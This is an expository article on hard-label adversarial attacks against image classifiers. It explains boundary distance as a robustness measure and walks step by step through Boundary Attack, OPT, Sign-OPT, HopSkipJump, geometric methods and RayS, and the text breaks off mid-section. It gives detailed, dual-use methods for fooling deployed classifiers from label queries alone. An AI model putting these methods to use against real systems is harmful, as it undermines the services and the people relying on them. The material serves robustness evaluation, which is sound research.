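# Hard-label adversarial attacks and decision-boundary distance as a measure of robustness, with RayS as the example

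## Background to label-only attacks and boundary distance

An adversarial attack on a classifier alters an input, usually very slightly, until the classifier gives it the wrong label. Most attacks use information from inside the classifier. In a hard-label attack (some papers write "decision-based attack"), the attacker sees only the predicted label for each input submitted and uses it to decide what to submit next. One submission with its returned label is a query. Such attacks show what an outsider could do to a deployed system. They also estimate the distance from each input to the nearest input with a different label, which can serve as a measure of the classifier's robustness. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) introduced an attack of the same name that serves both purposes, and averaging its distance estimates over a test set is one way to rank models.

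### Classifiers, small changes and norms

An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. These 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, make the image a point x in a 3,072-dimensional space. A neural network computes ten scores from x, one per class, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one. The predicted label is the class i with the largest probability F(x)ᵢ, or C(x) = argmaxᵢ F(x)ᵢ in the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). The predicted labels divide the space into regions, and the decision boundary is where regions with different labels meet.

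An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to an original input x but gets a wrong label. Papers usually require that the classifier labelled x correctly, though Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some count any change of label. If x shows a cat, an untargeted attack succeeds with any label other than "cat", while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, such as "ship". An untargeted attack can be built by running a targeted attack for each wrong class and keeping the result closest to x. Boundary distance is untargeted because it is measured to the nearest boundary, whichever class is on the other side.

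How close x′ is to x is commonly measured by one of two norms of the change δ = x′ − x. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … ), and the L∞ norm is the largest single entry in absolute value, max |δᵢ|. The two norms can rank changes differently. Shifting every one of the 3,072 numbers up or down by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of about 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing just one number from 0 to 1 makes both norms equal 1, so this change is smaller than the first in L2 but about 32 times larger in L∞.

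The perturbation limit ε is the largest change an attack may make and still count as successful. Most work on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ norm uses 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale in which image files store colour values. This limit is a convention, although some values are clearly too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that anyone who may change each value by more than 0.5 on a 0–1 scale can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Neither norm tracks human perception very well. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

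### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ mainly in what the attacker can learn from the classifier. An attacker who has the weights can compute a gradient with one backward pass through the network. The gradient gives, for each of the 3,072 input numbers, how fast a chosen quantity would rise or fall if that number changed.

Somebody who can only submit inputs, but gets the class scores back, can imitate this. Raise one number slightly and the probability of "cat" drops from 0.912 to 0.911. Do the same for every number in turn, and the 3,072 small differences make up an approximate gradient. (Practical score-based attacks have found cheaper ways.)

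With labels only, the same experiment will typically return "cat" 3,072 times. The label is constant throughout the interior of a region, so a small change there doesn't help the attacker find which direction leads out. This makes label-only access the hardest of the three levels. Chen and Gu write that the informative clues lie around the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the prediction. The attacker has to find the boundary before learning much else. Finding one point on it is fairly easy. The attacker starts with a heavily altered image that the classifier already labels "dog", queries the midpoint between it and the original, keeps the half that still has "cat" at one end and another label at the other, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the crossing to about a thousandth of the starting interval, but they give only the distance to the boundary along one line in a space with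 3,072 dimensions.

Researchers consistently use "white-box" to mean full knowledge of the model, but they define "black-box" differently. Chen and Gu reserve it for attackers who receive scores. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, applies it to anyone with minimal knowledge and counts both labels and confidences as query access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already noted that authors were using the same words with different meanings. "Score-based" and "hard-label" avoid this problem. An attacker can also bypass these levels of access with a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, attacking it with full access, and hoping that the result also fools the target.

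Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, gave two reasons to use label-only attacks even when the evaluator has the model's weights. First, deployed systems rarely reveal their scores, so label-only attacks are closer to what an outsider can do. Second, many simple defences rely on gradient masking, which degrades the gradient and can stop a gradient-based attack without moving the decision boundary. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that label-only attacks are much slower, but recommend trying at least one because a defence has fewer ways of blocking it by accident.

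### Two questions about robustness

An evaluator can ask whether any error lies within ε of the input. As an optimisation problem, for an input x with correct label y:

minimise 1{C(x′) = y} over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol 1{·} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 0 if an adversarial example exists and 1 if none does. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs for which the minimum is 1.

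Or the evaluator can ask how far away the nearest error is:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖∞ over x′, subject to C(x′) ≠ y

The answer is the boundary distance, and an attack built to find it is called a minimum-norm attack. In both problems, x′ must also remain a valid image, with every number between 0 and 1. Hard-label attacks often restate the second problem in terms of directions. Let g(d), the boundary radius, be the distance from x along direction d at which the label first changes. The attack then tries to minimise g(d) over all directions. This form suits an attacker without access to scores, because the halving procedure above can estimate g(d) from labels alone.

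Carlini and colleagues list both quantities as common definitions of robustness. They define the first with a worst-case loss instead of the yes-or-no indicator, and they allow either the mean or the median for the second.

An input withstands every change of size up to ε exactly when its boundary distance is greater than ε, so the distances for all test images determine robust accuracy at every ε. Suppose four test images have distances 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10, and the model already misclassifies the first. Robust accuracy is 50% at ε = 8/255 and 25% at ε = 0.05, and the mean distance is 0.04. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve. Robust accuracy at a single ε does not determine the distances. If half the images survive at 8/255, their distances could be just above that limit or far above it.

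### Surrogate losses, PGD and adversarial training

The indicator in the first problem is flat nearly everywhere, so an optimiser that follows slopes cannot use it. Attackers with access to scores or weights therefore replace it with a surrogate loss, a smooth function that tends to rise as the classifier gets closer to an error. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates and found that the best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three. Cross-entropy, which earlier papers had suggested most often, came last. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified one way it fails. If p_y is so near 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero.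 On one published CIFAR-10 model this happened for almost every coordinate, and the gradient attack made no progress until they divided all the scores by a constant. That division changes no label, so the original model had the same adversarial examples, and a hard-label attacker would have seen no difference between the two versions.

PGD, short for projected gradient descent, is the standard way to optimise the surrogate. It repeats one update:

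xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here L is the surrogate loss, ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the image, α the step size, and Π the projection that brings the result back within ε of the original. Despite its name, the method increases the loss, because the attacker wants it to be high. On the CIFAR-10 image, each step moves all 3,072 numbers up or down by α, according to the sign of each number's gradient, then clips any that are more than 8/255 from their original values. Taking a single step of size ε gives an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points inside the permitted region. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better.

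Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues instead posed a nested problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

PGD approximately solves the inner maximisation for each batch of training images, and the network then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, both on the 0–255 scale. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Robustness also required a larger network, since small ones trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image.

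### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An adversarial example at distance 0.03 proves that the boundary is at most 0.03 away, but a closer example may exist. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, write this as ‖x − x̃‖ ≥ d(x), where x̃ is the example the attack found and d(x) is the true boundary distance. For example, if the line from "cat" to "dog" crosses the boundary several times, the halving procedure converges on one of the crossings, which may not be the nearest. Even if it finds the nearest crossing on that line, the boundary may be closer in another direction.

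Measured robust accuracy is also one-sided, always at or above the true value. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but a failed attack may only have been too weak or run out of queries. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The lowest figure is the most informative because it is closest to the true value.

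Even a respectable attack can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reported a difference of over 22% between the bounds that PGD and its own attack gave for one adversarially trained model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than 10% for 13 models.

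Each attack gives an upper bound on the boundary distance, so an evaluator can run several on the same image and keep the closest adversarial example that any of them finds. A lower bound requires a certificate, which proves that no adversarial example exists within some radius of a particular input. Computing the exact distance is impractical for deep networks, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that certified radii were often far smaller than the robustness that the best uncertified defences appeared to have.

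These problems complicate comparisons between models. Carlini and colleagues stress that no attack is strongest against every model, because each makes assumptions that may suit one network and not another. Under a fixed query budget, a defence that slows the search will make a model look more robust even if its decision boundary has not moved. Errors in estimated distances can also distort comparisons. If an attack overestimates the mean distance by 0.02 for one model and by 0.005 for another, the first gains a 0.015 advantage without being any more robust.

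## Attacks that follow the boundary or estimate its gradient

A binary search between an image and a misclassified one measures the distance to the boundary along a single line. To find the nearest part of the boundary, the attacker has to keep changing direction. One family of attacks treats directions as a continuous space. These attacks change the current direction slightly and use the returned labels to judge whether the boundary is closer in the new direction. Most of them aim for a small L2 distance.

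### Boundary Attack: a random walk

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues was the first attack of this kind to work on large image networks. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, which need not resemble the original, and shrinks the difference between the two. Most earlier attacks started from the original image and moved away from it until the label changed. For an untargeted attack, the attacker creates the starting image by drawing every pixel value at random between 0 and 255, and redraws it if the classifier returns the original label. A targeted attack starts from an image of the target class.

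Call the original image x, the current misclassified image x̃, and the L2 distance between them R. One iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for every coordinate. Rescale this random vector to length aR, where a is a small fraction, and clip it where the sum with x̃ would leave the valid range of pixel values.
2. Add the vector to x̃ and project the result onto the sphere of radius R around x. The candidate has now moved sideways and is exactly as far from the original as before.
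3. Query the candidate. If the classifier returns the original label, discard the candidate and keep x̃.
4. Otherwise move the candidate towards x by a small fraction b of the distance and query again. If the label is still wrong, the candidate replaces x̃. If not, x̃ stays.

With R = 10, a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, the sideways step has length 1 and a successful iteration reduces the distance to 9.9.

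The attack adjusts a and b as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of those steps should land on the wrong-label side. If the share is much lower, the boundary curves too sharply for steps of this size, so the attack reduces a. It increases a if the share is 50% or more. It adjusts b in the same way, using the success rate of the inward steps. The boundary usually looks flatter as x̃ approaches x, which leaves less to gain from each inward step. The attack has converged when b gets close to zero.

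On a CIFAR-10 network, the Boundary Attack found adversarial examples about as close to the original images as those found by DeepFool, a gradient attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear. The median squared L2 distance per coordinate was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ for DeepFool. Ten runs on the same image ended in essentially two different places, at similar distances from the original. Brendel and colleagues also attacked networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that saturates the softmax and so makes the gradient vanish. FGSM failed on these networks, but the Boundary Attack still found adversarial examples. They describe the distances as fairly similar with and without the defence, but on CIFAR-10 the median squared distance rose from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, an increase of about 1.5 times in the distance itself. The defence may have moved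 the boundary a little or made the attack's walk along it harder, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

On ResNet-50, a standard network for the 1,000-class ImageNet photographs, the attack used about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, though it needed far fewer to find a change that people could not see. Many of the queries were wasted because very few random proposals point in a useful direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.014. Each rejected proposal uses at least one query, and the attack uses the result only to adjust its step sizes.

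### OPT: minimising the boundary radius

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) replaced the walk with a direct search for the direction d with the smallest boundary radius g(d). This attack is usually called OPT.

A slight change in d usually changes g only slightly, even for some discontinuous classifiers. The paper plots g for a two-dimensional example with gradient-boosted decision trees, whose regions have jagged edges, and the curve has no breaks. In principle, g can still jump. If a ray only just clips a protruding part of another region, a small turn can make it miss that part, and the first label change is then much further out.

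To measure g for the first direction, the attacker queries points at regular intervals along the ray, x + α·d, x + 2α·d and so on (with d scaled to length 1), until the label changes. A binary search between the last two points then narrows down the crossing. Using binary search alone would use fewer queries, but it could find a later crossing instead of the first. The coarse search can also miss the first crossing, but only if it steps over a region thinner than α.

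Later measurements start from the previous radius, because the new direction is only a small tilt of the old one. Suppose the previous radius was 0.400. The attacker first queries the new direction at that radius. If the label is still correct, the attacker increases the radius by 1% at a time until the label changes. If the label is already wrong, the attacker decreases the radius by 1% at a time until it is correct again. If the label is correct at 0.400 and wrong at 0.404, the boundary lies in an interval of length 0.004. Ten halvings shrink this interval to about 0.000004, for a total of 12 queries to compute one value of g.

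With values of g available, finite differences give an estimate of its gradient:

ĝ = [ g(d + βu) − g(d) ] / β · u

Here u is a vector of independent normal random numbers and β is 0.005. The estimate ĝ points along u if tilting towards u increases the radius, and the opposite way if tilting reduces it. The attacker then updates d ← d − ηĝ, which turns d towards a smaller radius. One random vector gives a very noisy estimate, so OPT averages the estimates from 20. It also tries several step sizes η at each update.

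At 12 queries per value of g, the 20 sampled directions take 240 queries, and every trial step size requires another measurement. The binary searches cannot be much coarser, because dividing by β = 0.005 multiplies any error in g by 200. An error of 0.0001 in one radius therefore shifts the estimated slope by 0.02.

The Boundary Attack had no convergence guarantee. Cheng and colleagues proved that if g is smooth and the measurements are accurate enough, their attack reaches a point where the gradient of g is close to zero, in a number of iterations proportional to the dimension. This point may be only a local minimum, so the distance found there may be larger than the true distance to the boundary.

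In tests by Cheng and colleagues on 100 images per dataset, OPT reached an average L2 distance of 1.05 on MNIST after about 52,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 1.11 after 143,000. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where OPT reached 0.163 after 77,000 queries and the Boundary Attack reached 0.158 after 124,000. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack eventually found slightly closer examples than OPT. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack did much better than both in the untargeted CIFAR-10 test, reaching 0.101. Brendel's team had found it about level with the Boundary Attack, but Cheng and colleagues say this was because Brendel's team used one fixed trade-off parameter instead of searching for the best value for each image.

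### Sign-OPT: one query per direction

Most of OPT's queries go into measuring exactly how much the radius changes. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, a paper that shares three authors with OPT, observed that finding out whether the radius rises or falls takes only one query. The attacker already knows g(d), so they place a point at that same distance along the tilted direction and look at the label:

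sign( g(d + βu) − g(d) ) = +1 if C( x + g(d) · (d + βu)/‖d + βu‖ ) = y, and −1 otherwise

If the label is still correct, the boundary must be further out in the new direction, so tilting towards u was a mistake. If the label is wrong, the attacker has already crossed the boundary and the new radius is smaller. (As with the binary search, this assumes that the ray crosses the boundary only once nearby.) The gradient estimate adds up the sampled directions with these signs:

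ĝ = (1/Q) · Σ sign( g(d + βu_q) − g(d) ) · u_q, summed over q = 1 … Q

The attacker updates d ← d − ηĝ as before and measures g itself only along the new direction and the trial directions of the line search. A larger Q gives a better gradient estimate but uses more queries per update. Cheng and colleagues chose Q = 200 after tuning on a few examples, and found that Q affected the attack's speed but not its final distance.

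Keeping only the sign of each difference loses little accuracy. If u has independent normal coordinates and g is locally linear, the average of sign(∇g · u) · u points exactly along the true gradient. With a limited number of samples, the estimate also contains a lot of random noise in other directions. In D dimensions, with Q much smaller than D, the cosine between the estimate and the gradient is roughly √(2Q/πD), which is about 0.2 for 200 signs on a CIFAR-10 image. For exact differences the cosine is roughly √(Q/D), so OPT's 20 directions give only about 0.08, and matching 200 signs would take 127 exact differences. At 12 queries each, those differences would take about 1,500 queries instead of 200. This reduction by a factor of seven or eight is consistent with the factor of 5 to 10 that Cheng and colleagues reported from their experiments.

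Their measurements of average L2 distance, again on 100 images per dataset, were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 4,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 12,000 queries | ImageNet, 4,000 queries | ImageNet, 30,000 queries | ImageNet, 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 3.12 | 0.78 | 209.63 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 0.29 | 0.24 | 16.69 | 13.27 | 12.88 |
| OPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 83.85 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
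| Sign-OPT | 0.26 | 0.13 | 23.19 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

The Biased Boundary Attack is a variant of the random walk that favours low-frequency noise, which forms smooth patterns rather than pixel-by-pixel static. Its full version also uses a substitute model, which was left out of the comparison. On ImageNet, it was ahead of Sign-OPT at 4,000 queries but hardly improved after that, so the ranking of two attacks can depend on how many queries the evaluator allows. The low-frequency bias speeds up early progress by leaving fewer directions to explore, but it also seems to keep the attack from reaching the closest adversarial examples.

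The convergence theorem for Sign-OPT is weaker than it looks. It bounds the expected size of the gradient by a constant times (√D/√T + D/√Q), where T is the number of iterations. The second term does not shrink as T grows. With D = 3,072 and Q = 200, it is about 217 before multiplying by the constant. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that the attack gets close to a minimum.

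A variant called SVM-OPT looks for the shortest vector that agrees with all of the same 200 signs, and it performed almost identically. *ADBA* (2024) goes further in avoiding exact measurements by comparing two directions at a single trial radius. Other attacks keep the objective g(d) but change the optimiser, including Prior-OPT and the ARS-OPT attack of *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025).

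### HopSkipJump: estimating the boundary's normal

Five months before Sign-OPT, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) improved the Boundary Attack in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, which also uses one query per sampled direction. They pointed out that the random walk's rejected proposals contain information. If most points to the left of a boundary point have the correct label and most points to the right have a wrong one, the misclassified region lies to the right, and an attacker needs both sets of labels to see this.

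The attack estimates the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Define φ(x′) as +1 if the classifier gets x′ wrong and −1 if it returns the original label. Around a boundary point x_t, draw B random unit vectors u_b and compute

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x_t + r·u_b) · u_b, summed over b = 1 … B

Vectors that lead into the wrong region count positively and the others negatively, so the sum tends to point from the correct region into the wrong one. OPT and Sign-OPT estimate how the radius changes with the direction from the original, while HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's orientation at one point in image space.

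The estimate is only reliable very close to the boundary, and a binary search stops slightly inside the misclassified region, so more than half of the samples may be labeled +1. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the mean of φ from each label and dividing by B − 1 instead of B. If 80 of 100 samples give +1, the mean is 0.6, so each of the 80 gets a weight of 0.4 and each of the 20 gets −1.6, which gives the two groups equal total weight. A large sampling radius r reaches parts of the boundary that curve away, while a very small r puts nearly all the samples on the same side. Chen and colleagues set r to the distance between x and the attack's latest misclassified point, divided by the dimension.

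Each step of the L2 version then goes outwards and comes back:

- Scale v to unit length and set the step size to ξ = ‖x_t − x‖/√t, where t is the number of the step.
- Query x_t + ξv. If the classifier returns the original label, halve ξ and try again until the label is wrong.
- Run a binary search on the line from this point back to the original x, and stop just on the wrong side of the boundary. The result is x_{t+1}.

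A small example shows why moving away from the original helps. Put the original at (0, 0) and let the boundary be the horizontal line at height 1, with wrong labels above it. The nearest boundary point is (0, 1), at distance 1. The attack is currently at (1, 1), at distance 1.41. The normal points straight up, so the first step, of size 1.41, leads to (1, 2.41). The line from there back to the origin crosses the boundary at (0.41, 1), which is 1.08 away. A second step reduces the distance to 1.03. Progress stops when the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, because a step along the normal then stays on that line, which crosses the boundary at the same point as before.

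The attack uses 100√t samples at step t, so that later estimates are more accurate. With the tolerance that Chen and colleagues recommend, the binary search takes 18 halvings for a CIFAR-10 image under L2. The paper's budget of 25,000 queries therefore allows about 50 steps, and estimating normals uses more than 90% of the queries.

HopSkipJumpAttack proves that its update converges to a point where the line from the original input meets the decision boundary at a right angle. The proof assumes two classes and the exact gradient. It also requires step sizes that shrink faster than 1/√t, so it doesn't cover the rule used in practice, which shrinks them at exactly 1/√t.

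On an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries, compared with 2.07 for OPT and 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.27, so HopSkipJump's advantage was much larger with fewer queries. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump used similar numbers of queries, though HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ended a little closer to the original image.

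### Geometric methods and the shape of the boundary

HopSkipJump uses hundreds of queries to estimate a normal to the boundary, and the best adversarial example doesn't improve during that time. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) showed that this produces long plateaus in a plot of distance against queries, and removed gradient estimation altogether. The attack assumes that the boundary is locally flat. It takes a random two-dimensional plane through the original x and the current boundary point x_b. In that plane a flat boundary is a straight line through x_b, and the point of the line nearest to x is the foot of the perpendicular. The attacker doesn't know the slope of the line, but for every possible slope the foot lies on the circle whose diameter is the segment from x to x_b, so the attack only needs to search that circle. SurFree tries a few angles on both sides, starting with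 the largest, and refines the first success by binary search. An angle of 20° reduces the distance by 6%. If none of the points it tries has a wrong label, the attack draws another plane.

On a perfectly flat boundary, working through a full set of perpendicular directions would lead to the nearest point. That would mean searching thousands of planes, so SurFree draws its directions from low-frequency patterns to shorten the distance quickly. Maho and colleagues claim that SurFree outperforms other attacks at budgets from a few hundred to about a thousand queries, and is only competitive with them beyond that.

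*Triangle Attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) assumes less about the boundary, requiring only that some adversarial example exists nearby. The original, the current adversarial example and the next one form a triangle. Let β be its angle at the original and α its angle at the next example. By the law of sines, the next example is closer to the original than the current one exactly when β + 2α > 180°. The attack searches for the largest β that still gives a wrong label, raising α after each success and lowering it after each failure. At α = 90°, where it starts, the candidates lie on SurFree's circle. A smaller α keeps the candidates further from the original, where a wrong label is easier to find, so the attack can adapt when the boundary is not flat. It also saves queries by not returning to the boundary after each step. Restricting the search to low frequencies proved essential,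 because the same search performed very poorly when Wang and colleagues ran it directly on pixels.

*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) again uses queries to estimate the normal. It searches the same kind of circle, but in the plane that contains the estimated normal instead of a random direction. Earlier attacks that searched in a straight line along the normal could miss a narrow region with the wrong label. The circle runs from the current boundary point to the original, so the search always has a wrong label at one end and the correct one at the other, and no point on it is further from the original than the current one. The method works best when the boundary has low curvature, as Reza and colleagues found it does in untargeted attacks. Regions for a particular target class tend to have more sharply curved boundaries, so the variant CGBA-H starts with a smaller turn towards the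 normal and halves it until it finds the target label. It then searches in a straight line towards the original.

Reza and colleagues say that their results refute the claim in the SurFree paper that attacks save queries by not estimating the normal. This conclusion seems too strong in general. An estimated normal gives a much better plane than a random choice, but estimating it takes a hundred queries or more before the first improvement, so a limit of a few hundred queries allows only a handful of estimates.

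*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of the four, also mixes the current direction with a normal. It adds the normal with a weight k and uses binary search to find k_bridge, the value at which the boundary radius is the same as with no normal added. For weights between zero and k_bridge, the radius should fall and then rise again. Wang and colleagues observed that setting k to two-thirds of k_bridge gives a nearly optimal direction. This is an empirical regularity, and it may not hold for a boundary with a very different shape.

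### Why methods built for L2 struggle under L∞

All four geometric methods rely on circles, perpendiculars or triangles, which apply to L2 distance. The points within a given L∞ distance of an image form a cube, and the nearest boundary point in L∞ usually lies in a different direction from the nearest in L2.

If the boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 and the original is at (0, 0), the nearest point under L2 is (0.6, 0.8), in the direction of the normal. Its L∞ distance is 0.8, the larger coordinate. The point (0.714, 0.714) is also on the line, but its L∞ distance is only 0.714. In general, the best direction under L∞ for a flat boundary is the sign of the normal, a vector that changes every coordinate by the same amount. L∞ distance depends only on the largest change, so an attack can change all the other coordinates equally without increasing the distance. An L2 attack leaves most of that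 permitted change unused.

L2 attacks overestimate the L∞ boundary distance by more in high dimensions. If the 3,072 coordinates of the boundary's normal behave like standard Gaussian random numbers, their largest absolute value is about 3.7 and their average absolute value is about 0.8. Moving along the normal, as a perfect L2 attack would, then gives an L∞ distance about 3.7 × 0.8 ≈ 3 times the minimum. The factor will differ for real boundaries, but the error is always an overestimate.

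OPT and Sign-OPT can measure the radius in L∞ instead, but both attacks rely on g being smooth. The L∞ norm of d depends only on its largest coordinate in absolute value, so g has a kink wherever several coordinates tie for largest. All 3,072 tie at a corner of the cube, which is exactly where the minimum lies for a flat boundary (unless some coordinates of the normal are zero).

Chen and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On an ImageNet ResNet, raising the budget from 1,000 to 20,000 queries cut OPT's median L2 distance from 33.6 to 5.3, but its median L∞ distance only from 0.287 to 0.248. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, OPT still had a median L∞ distance of 0.073 after 20,000 queries, compared with 0.005 for HopSkipJump. An evaluator who relied on OPT alone, with the usual limit of 8/255 (0.031), would have counted more than half of the images as robust, although the network had no defence.

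HopSkipJump does better because it has a separate L∞ version. It steps along the sign of the estimated normal, then returns to the boundary by clipping every coordinate to a shrinking cube around the original image. With 1,000 queries, about 70% of its adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 were within 8/255 of the original, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same share. Even so, taking signs from a noisy estimate is inefficient. If the estimate has a cosine of 0.2 with the true normal and both vectors have normally distributed coordinates, only about 56% of the signs are right, and a step along them makes about a fifth of the progress that the correct signs would. RayS, which outperformed both Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump in Chen and Gu's L∞ tests, searches over sign directions without estimating a gradient.

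## How the RayS attack works

Like OPT and Sign-OPT, RayS looks for the direction with the smallest boundary radius g(d), but it considers only sign directions, whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. It takes the best direction so far, flips some of its signs, and keeps the new direction if the boundary is closer that way. RayS doesn't estimate a gradient, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a step size, sampling radius or number of random samples. Chen and Gu describe the attack as free of hyperparameters apart from the query budget, though the binary search also has a tolerance, which matters a little towards the end of a long run.

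### Why only sign directions

With D numbers in the input, the problem becomes

minimise g(d) over all d in {−1, +1}ᴰ

A CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² sign directions, or about 10⁹²⁵, so an attacker can try only a tiny fraction of them. Along a sign direction, every number changes by the same amount ρ, so the change has an L∞ norm of ρ and an L2 norm of ρ√D. Chen and Gu measure g in L2, but √D is the same for every sign direction, so the direction with the smallest L2 radius also has the smallest L∞ radius. For a CIFAR-10 image, √D is about 55.4, and the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 corresponds to an L2 radius of 1.74.

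If the boundary is flat, at least one sign direction always reaches it at the minimum L∞ distance, so searching only sign directions doesn't exclude the best result. Suppose the classifier computes a score w·x + b and makes an error when the score is below 0. Moving by ρ along a sign direction d changes the score by ρ(w·d). The lowest value of w·d is −‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so an input with score s > 0 has a boundary distance of s/‖w‖₁.

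For a curved boundary, the restriction is only a heuristic. Chen and Gu point out that FGSM, which treats the surrogate loss as linear, always ends at a corner of the L∞ ball. They also cite an earlier finding that PGD's solutions lie mostly at corners. That finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because PGD tends to end at corners partly due to its equal-sized steps and clipping.

RayS can miss a small region of errors near the input. Suppose the input is at (0, 0) and the errors fill a disc of radius 0.02 around (0.1, 0). The nearest error is at (0.08, 0), an L∞ distance of 0.08. In two dimensions the sign directions are the four diagonals, which all miss the disc because they pass no closer than about 0.07 to its centre. RayS would report an error further out along a diagonal, or none.

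### Greedy flips and the fast check

Chen and Gu first describe a naive version that flips one sign at a time. It starts from the direction (1, 1, …, 1) with the best radius set to infinity. It then flips the sign of each coordinate in turn, keeping the flip if the radius shrinks. After the last coordinate, it starts again from the first.

If the boundary is flat, the attack can test each sign flip independently. Flipping coordinate i changes w·d by −2wᵢdᵢ, which helps exactly when dᵢ and wᵢ have the same sign. Once the attack has found any direction that crosses the boundary, a single pass over the coordinates corrects every wrong sign. When the boundary is curved, the effect of a flip depends on the other signs, so a flip that failed on one pass may succeed on the next.

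Measuring the radius after every flip would take a binary search of a dozen or so queries, and most flips don't help. RayS therefore begins with the fast check, a single query at the best radius found so far:

x + r_best · d′/‖d′‖₂

Here d′ is the new direction. If the classifier still returns the correct label, RayS discards d′ after one query. If the label is wrong, the boundary in that direction is at r_best or closer, and RayS runs a binary search between 0 and r_best to find the new radius. Sign-OPT makes almost the same query, as Chen and Gu acknowledge, but combines 200 such results into a gradient estimate. RayS acts on each result immediately and keeps no record of failed directions.

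The binary search in the paper's Algorithm 2 has its test reversed. If the label at the midpoint is correct, the boundary must be further out, so the search should continue in the outer half of the interval, but the printed version continues in the inner half. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 0.4 and the boundary is at 0.3. The label at 0.2 is correct, so the printed search continues between 0 and 0.2 and shrinks towards zero. It would return a tiny radius at which the label is still correct. If the boundary were at 0.1, the label at 0.2 would be wrong, and the printed search would move outwards and return 0.4, the radius it started with.

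Chen and Gu's released code does the test correctly, lowering the upper end of the interval when the midpoint has a wrong label and raising the lower end otherwise. The code also fixes a smaller error in the naive algorithm. The printed loop returns to coordinate 1 as soon as its counter reaches D, so it never flips the last coordinate.

### Flipping blocks of signs

The naive version can fail to find any direction that reaches the boundary. With w = (1, 1, 1, 1), for example, the all-ones direction leads away from the boundary, and so does every direction with a single minus sign. The attack would test the same four flips until the query budget ran out.

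Chen and Gu used a hierarchical version, which flips whole blocks of signs, in all their experiments. It begins by flipping all D signs together. It then divides the direction into two blocks and tries flipping each, then four blocks, then eight, until each block contains a single coordinate. From then on it behaves like the naive version. For a flat boundary, this order finds a crossing within three directions, except when the two halves of w have equal sums. If the all −1 direction does not cross, flipping one of the two halves of the all-ones direction will.

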